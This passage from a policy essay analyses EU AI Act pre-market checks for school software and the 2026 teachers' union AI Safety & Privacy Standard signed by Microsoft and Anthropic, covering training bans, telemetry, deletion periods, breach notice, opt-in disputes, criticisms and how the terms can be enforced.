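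India's age limit is higher than COPPA's, so a 15-year-old has more protection from a shopping app in India than in the United States. At school, however, an Indian 15-year-old may have less protection than a Danish pupil, whose municipality must show that each use of the pupil's data is necessary for teaching.

### The case for checks before sale

A school cannot test scoring software properly by itself because it does not have thousands of essays that people have already marked, and a single class is too small to show whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups. A company can run that test once for every customer. Even a review of the documentation could help. For example, a careful reviewer should have noticed that Amira's published formula appears to reward children for pausing while they read.

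The cost of compliance falls most heavily on small companies. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put this cost at about €6,000 to €7,000 for an AI system worth €170,000. A supporting study found that a company with no quality management system might have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. Google can easily afford that, but a start-up with a few school customers may decide not to sell marking software.

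Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly gave companies more time without fixing this. This is somewhat unfair, because the Omnibus did reduce the burden on smaller companies. They can use a simplified form for their technical documentation and match their quality management to their size, although the simpler form does not make representative essays cheaper to collect.

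Despite this expense, schools get less independent checking than they might expect. The company defines its product's purpose, decides whether an exemption applies, and assesses its own compliance. Among the uses on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. A company can therefore put the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, on exam-marking software that no outsider has tested, though many parents will assume it was independently tested.

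Companies that claim an exemption must still enter their product in a public EU database. The European Union shortened this entry in 2026, and companies no longer have to summarize their reasons in it. Regulators can ask for the full reasoning, but parents and rival companies that could have spotted a bad argument will not see it.

Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover give companies a reason to assess themselves honestly, if regulators investigate. The Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office the only regulator for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would probably include Gemini in Google Classroom. This should prevent disputes like Microsoft's in Austria over which country's regulator was responsible, but a start-up that uses another company's model will still answer to a national authority.

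Outside assessors would not solve everything. Internet Safety Labs found that privacy certifications often made school apps no safer, and an assessor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. A check before sale can also miss faults that appear later, as the "temporary technical issue" in Massachusetts may have. The Act requires companies to keep monitoring high-risk systems after sale, but in Massachusetts a teacher found the problem.

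The EU could require independent tests only for software that helps decide exam results or admission, where a mistake is hardest to undo. It could also publish the error rates for different groups of pupils. Education ministries could pay for one test on behalf of all their schools. This would cost a start-up less than hiring its own assessor, and the assessor would no longer depend on the company for its fee.

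## Contracts as regulation and the teachers' union agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

A school district can limit what a company does with student data by writing the limits into its contract, without waiting for a new law. But few districts have the bargaining power to make Microsoft rewrite its terms. In 2026 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, negotiated one set of terms for any district to use. Microsoft signed in September and Anthropic joined in November.

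The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a 31-page contract between AI companies and the academy, a teacher training centre that the union runs with money from some of those companies. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, signed for the academy, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed for the company. Microsoft is contractually bound to the academy and must offer the same protections to any American school that buys its education products and asks for them. Private schools and teenagers can therefore benefit, even where FERPA and COPPA do not protect them.

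### The ten principles

| Principle | What the company must do | A limit in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | Not train or improve AI models on school users' data | It may improve safety filters with them |
| 2. Minimisation | Collect only what the product strictly needs | A district can approve tracking or biometrics in writing |
| 3. Ownership | Never sell the data; let the district export and delete them | Deletion can take 180 days |
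| 4. Oversight and explainability | Allow human review; publish how the product works | No explanation of individual results |
| 5. Accountability | Report breaches within 72 hours; hold outside certifications | No fixed deadline for fixing a violation |
| 6. Security | Use multi-factor authentication for staff; have outsiders test its defences yearly | The academy sees the full results only on request and in confidence |
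| 7. Families | Publish a plain-language guide to its products | Families cannot enforce this |
| 8. Equity | Pay for an independent study of how AI works for different pupils | Only the union side can enforce this |
| 9. New features and switching | Give notice of major changes; let districts leave with their data | Notice periods depend on the district's contract |
| 10. After the contract | Obey the bans on training and sale indefinitely | The duty to report breaches may end after two years |

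The principles protect teachers' data as well as pupils'. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the definition of student data includes keystrokes and eye-tracking. The signed definition mentions neither, but it includes "behavioral patterns" and metadata, which would probably cover both.

### Training, telemetry and the safety exception

The training ban covers fine-tuning and benchmarking, and it applies to data the company collected before it signed. It also covers de-identified data derived from pupils' work. FERPA and California's AB 1159 both leave more room for training on such data, so the ban is probably the Standard's best clause.

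The ban does not cover telemetry, which the Standard defines as technical and operational data that nobody could reasonably link to a student or teacher. Microsoft can use telemetry to "make product improvements", such as rewriting the second hint in an exercise if 40% of pupils give up after seeing it. It cannot use telemetry for advertising, profiling, inferring behaviour or "generative-model training".

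The restriction covers only "generative" models, so Microsoft could apparently use telemetry to train other kinds, such as a model that predicts when servers will be busy. That example is harmless, but Sparks' summary, that telemetry cannot train AI models at all, is broader than the text.

Sparks also warns that AI can identify people by combining pieces of anonymous text, such as a pupil's essay about a family holiday and a teacher's request for help with a letter about a divorce. The Standard protects against this fairly well, because it covers essays and prompts even when names are removed. The risk is greater for click logs if the company wrongly decides that nobody could link them to a child.

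The safety exception lets the company use protected data to detect and prevent harm, including self-harm, grooming, bullying and cyberattacks. If a student tells a school chatbot that he wants to hurt himself, the company may keep the message for as long as "reasonably necessary" and use it to improve the filter meant to catch such messages, but not to improve the chatbot's tutoring.

This exception is defensible, since a filter that can't recognize how children write about self-harm is dangerous. But it sets no maximum number of days, and the company may build the filter into a larger model, where outsiders would struggle to tell a safety improvement from a general one. The company bears the burden of proof, and if the academy asks, a senior officer must confirm each year that no data leaked from safety systems into other models. The academy's checklist includes an annual review of this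 statement.

### Minimisation and deletion

The second principle prohibits keystroke logging, constant attention monitoring, long-term profiling and biometrics unless the district explicitly approves them in writing. This exception is sensible for a feature such as dictation, but it gives parents no veto. Microsoft also negotiated an exemption for Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help pupils practise public speaking.

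The company must assess the privacy risks of important new features before turning them on. It follows its own standard practices for these assessments and shares the documentation only on request and in confidence.

If the company is only a processor, the school must obtain any parental consent that COPPA requires. Microsoft describes itself as a processor in an addendum. The Edmodo case showed that such a term may not free the company from its own responsibility. A district can at least employ a lawyer to review one, unlike the teachers Edmodo relied on.

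The company must keep pupils' data in North America or the European Union. AllHere allegedly used servers in Japan and Australia, which would probably have broken this rule, and in Sweden, which would not.

Districts can set their own retention periods, and the academy intends to delete its own prompts and replies after every session. But once a district orders deletion, the company has up to 180 days to clear the data from its active systems. Backups have a separate 180-day limit, and the text is unclear about whether that period runs at the same time or starts afterwards. If it starts afterwards, a copy could survive for almost a year. These limits are too long for a document with "Highest Level of Protection" on its cover, given that MagicSchool promises to delete data within 60 days of a contract ending.

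### Explainability and human review

The company must publish a plain-language account of how its products generate outputs, what data the models were trained on, and how the products are known to fail. A parent may learn from this general documentation that the software misjudges some essays, but not why it gave her daughter's essay a C. The Standard does not require the company to break down a score or explain what would have changed it.

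The human review requirement is also weaker than reported. Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, reports that companies cannot let AI make decisions "without a human reviewing them", but the text only bars decisions made "without allowing for meaningful human review". A marking program could therefore comply if teachers are able to check its grades, even if none of them do.

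The Standard lists automated grading without review and automated placement in ability groups as prohibited uses. The academy must teach educators not to do these things, but the company does not have to block them. The Standard also says that offering its protections puts no obligations on districts.

The union got more on testing. Within 12 months, each company must fund a peer-reviewed study of how AI used in schools performs for different groups of pupils. The academy or an independent university chooses the researchers, and the company cannot edit, delay or suppress their findings. Parents in New Mexico had little such evidence about Amira.

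### Breach notice, audits and remedies

Under the Standard, the company must notify a district within 72 hours of becoming aware of a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach, even if it is still investigating. Microsoft had already promised notice within 72 hours, but its existing terms, quoted in The Language Firm's *The Vendor Language Brief*, count from when Microsoft officially declares an incident. The Standard's 72 hours begin sooner, so delaying the declaration doesn't extend the deadline.

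The ninth and tenth principles conflict on how long a company must report breaches after a contract ends. Under the ninth, the company must report them for as long as it holds the data, while under the tenth, the duty ends after two years even if the company still holds the data. Sparks describes the duty as permanent, which is true only under the ninth. A district that adopts the terms should resolve this contradiction in its own contract.

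ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026) reports that, according to the union, the agreement requires third-party compliance audits. The required audits are mostly for certifications in security, privacy and AI management. They examine a company's controls and procedures, so an auditor could approve all of these without checking whether pupils' essays had ended up in a training set. Microsoft does not yet hold the AI management certification, and its target date is 31 December 2027, nearly 16 months into a two-year agreement. Districts get no general right to use their own auditors.

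If Microsoft breaks a promise, the academy must give it a "reasonable" time to fix the violation, with no maximum. The academy cannot expel Microsoft merely for not having finished the fix, as long as the company is working on it diligently. If the violation continues, the academy can end Microsoft's participation and announce this publicly, normally after giving the company five business days to comment. In urgent cases, such as banned training on pupils' data, the academy can go straight to court.

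A district that has added the terms can cancel its contract over a serious violation that Microsoft fails to fix. It can also seek damages, but only those that the contract or the law allows. If the contract caps damages, the cap probably still applies.

Microsoft can also withdraw from the Standard before the two years are up, on 60 days' notice. The bans on selling data and training on them last indefinitely. A district that has already written the other protections into its contract should keep them until that contract ends, so districts have good reason to adopt the terms early.

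### A school chatbot and a word processor

The Standard applies to generative AI that a company has "primarily designed and marketed" for pupils, teachers and administrators, and that they log in to under a school's agreement. It excludes general-purpose productivity, search and communication products, even when schools buy them.

Suppose the girl with the *Macbeth* essay goes to school in a district that has added the terms. If she asks her question to a Microsoft chatbot built for schools, the terms protect her message and bar Microsoft from training its models on it, apart from safety filters. She then opens Word with the same school account and asks its AI assistant to improve her first paragraph. Word is a general-purpose productivity product, so the ten principles probably don't apply, but privacy law and Microsoft's ordinary contract with the school still do.

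Her district could argue that an AI feature made for pupils counts even if it is part of Word, because the definition covers "services or features". Microsoft may have seen this risk, since it asked for an exemption for Speaker Coach, a part of PowerPoint.

AB 1159 removes nearly the same wording from California's SOPIPA. Governor Newsom signed the bill the day after the union and Microsoft announced their contract. A simpler definition would cover any AI feature that a student reaches through a school account.

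The definition covers only generative AI, so it also leaves out much monitoring software and speech recognition of the kind Amira uses. Start-ups are another gap. Sparks mentions Khanmigo and PowerSchool as outside vendors whose data handling must meet the Standard, but this applies only when they work as subprocessors for a company that has signed. Microsoft's signature does not protect a district that buys directly from PowerSchool.

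### Whether districts have to opt in

According to Gioino, Smith said the protections would take effect on 1 November for every district Microsoft works with, even if the district did nothing. ABC News and Sparks also reported that the terms would apply to existing contracts from that date.

The signed text contradicts this. The company's obligations are to customers who have "opted in", and districts can enforce the protections once their own agreements include them. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, likewise states that from 1 November the protections are "available" and districts "can add them" without renegotiating or renewing. The AFT's press release also says that districts "can incorporate" them.

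In December, a month after the supposed start, Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools* cited Microsoft executive Justin Spelhaug as saying that about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding the terms. This is the clearest evidence that not every district already had them, since districts with the terms would have no need to add them. Two dozen is about 0.2% of the roughly 13,000 school districts in the United States.

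Smith may have meant that Microsoft would apply the Standard to all schools' data. That would be useful, but a district that had not adopted the terms could not sue under its contract to enforce them. Weingarten said that anything less than legally enforceable provisions is "simply a wish list", and in December the Standard was still close to that for most districts.

### Anthropic's version and the companies that have not signed

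Anthropic's agreement took effect on 10 November. The copy published by the National Academy for AI Instruction has the same definitions, two-year term and basic ban on training as Microsoft's agreement.

The main reported difference is that districts don't have to request the Anthropic terms. *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that the Standard "automatically applies" to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, and *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) also reports that the terms apply to existing agreements. However, the signed text still refers to customers who have opted in, so a district should get written confirmation that its own contract has changed. The agreement reaches thousands of schools, according to AFT (2026).

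Claude for Teachers is free to verified American teachers, who can sign up without their district. The Standard requires an agreement between the company and an educational institution, so it probably does not cover an account a teacher opens alone. Sparks reports that Anthropic warned in August that teachers who upload pupils' work without district approval might break FERPA. Anthropic's school terms address this by allowing the company to act as a "School Official" under that law, but only if the school appoints it.

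OpenAI said in September that it was discussing a similar agreement, but it had not announced one by early December. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025, according to Education Week. Weingarten contacted Google before the Microsoft announcement, hoping it would sign. Google did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether it would offer similar protections. Without Google, the Standard does not cover the largest supplier of technology to American schools.

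### The earlier model agreement

Districts had been sharing contract terms for years before the union did. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a group of school systems and education technology companies, published its National Data Privacy Agreement in 2020. After one district signs it with a company, the company can offer the same terms to other districts, usually in the same state. Those districts only have to countersign, so a small district can get the terms a large one negotiated.

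| | AI Safety and Privacy Standard, 2026 | National Data Privacy Agreement, 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Generative AI made primarily for education | Whatever the district and company list |
| De-identified data | No AI training, with some room for telemetry | Company may use them to develop its educational products |
| Deletion after a request | Up to 180 days | Up to 60 days |
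| Breach notice | 72 hours from awareness or reasonable suspicion | 72 hours from confirmation |
| Audit by the district | No general right | Once a year, or after a breach |

The older agreement is better on deletion and audits, and a district can list Word in it. It was written before chatbots reached classrooms, so it does not specifically address AI training. It also permits product development with de-identified data, which the union's terms restrict.

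The Standard lets a district add its protections to an existing privacy agreement, but they must not reduce any greater protection already there. A district could therefore keep the 60-day deletion limit and add the training ban. It should also state which document takes precedence if the two conflict.

### Criticisms of the agreement and of the union

The children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the limits on data but objected to the overall approach. *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (Verghese, 2026) reports the argument of Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, that the agreement avoids the question of whether pupils should use AI in school at all. Fairplay wants a five-year pause on generative AI in schools. Golin fears that schools will take good privacy terms as proof that a product is safe and helps children learn. Kelly Clancy, a parent who campaigned for New York City's moratorium,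 told Keierleber that the Standard was "a giant nothingburger" because it did not deal with AI's effects on learning and well-being.

Clancy's verdict is too harsh on well-being, since the Standard bans chatbots designed to make pupils emotionally dependent. The Standard does require very little evidence that the products teach anything, but the union never presented the contract as a reason to use AI with young children. Weingarten had called in May for a ban on pupils' use of AI in elementary schools, and Michael Mulgrew, who leads the AFT's New York City affiliate, supports the city's moratorium.

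Golin also complained that the agreement makes schools enforce the rules, which he considers a job for regulators. He wants a law that attorneys general and families can enforce. Weingarten also wants the safeguards in law, and defends the contract as a response to the "almost total absence" of federal and state AI regulation. She overstates the gap, because California had just restricted AI training on student data and Florida had adopted its own rules for schools. A contract can still protect students in states that have done neither. But only two dozen districts have shown interest, which is good evidence for Golin's view that schools are not in a position to enforce the rules.

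Other critics object to the union's ties with the companies. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for the academy, a five-year project worth $23 million. The essay *An Uncomfortable Union* accuses teachers' unions of getting "cozy" with companies that seek to undo the profession. The blog post *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025) complains that neither the partnership contracts nor a full account of the money was public.

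The AFT replied in its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) that it was acting out of "strategic necessity, not blind trust", because staying away would leave teachers out of decisions that affect them. Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025) reports that educators design and lead the courses, which include tools from several companies, and that the union owns the materials.

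These answers deal with the training courses better than with the Standard. Microsoft helps fund the academy, which decides whether the company has broken the agreement. Expelling Microsoft would mean a public fight with a major funder. Microsoft must also pay for the union's legal defence if a school or user sues the union over one of the products, but it makes no such promise to districts. None of this shows that the union went easy on Microsoft, and the union published the terms. But someone the companies don't fund should decide whether they have violated the agreements.

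### Who can enforce the terms

A district is in the strongest position once it adds the protections to its contract, because it can then cancel, claim damages or ask a court to stop a violation. But it may lack evidence of a violation, since most of the relevant activity happens on the company's servers.

The academy and the AFT can enforce Microsoft's promises to them even if no district opts in. Only they can enforce the promises about the family guides and the equity study.

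Parents have almost no direct power, although the AFT's press release said the agreement "hands parents and educators control". The Standard states that no outsider can enforce the section on family guides. A parent could argue that she should be able to sue over the rest of the contract because it exists to protect her child, but American courts usually want clear evidence that the parties intended this. Only companies that are controllers must answer families' questions directly. Since Microsoft calls itself a processor, parents will have to ask the school, as the father in Austria did.

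The Standard could still help families in districts that have not adopted it. If Microsoft publicly claims to follow these rules for all schools and doesn't, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat the claim as deceptive, so Smith's statement about 1 November might be useful to parents.
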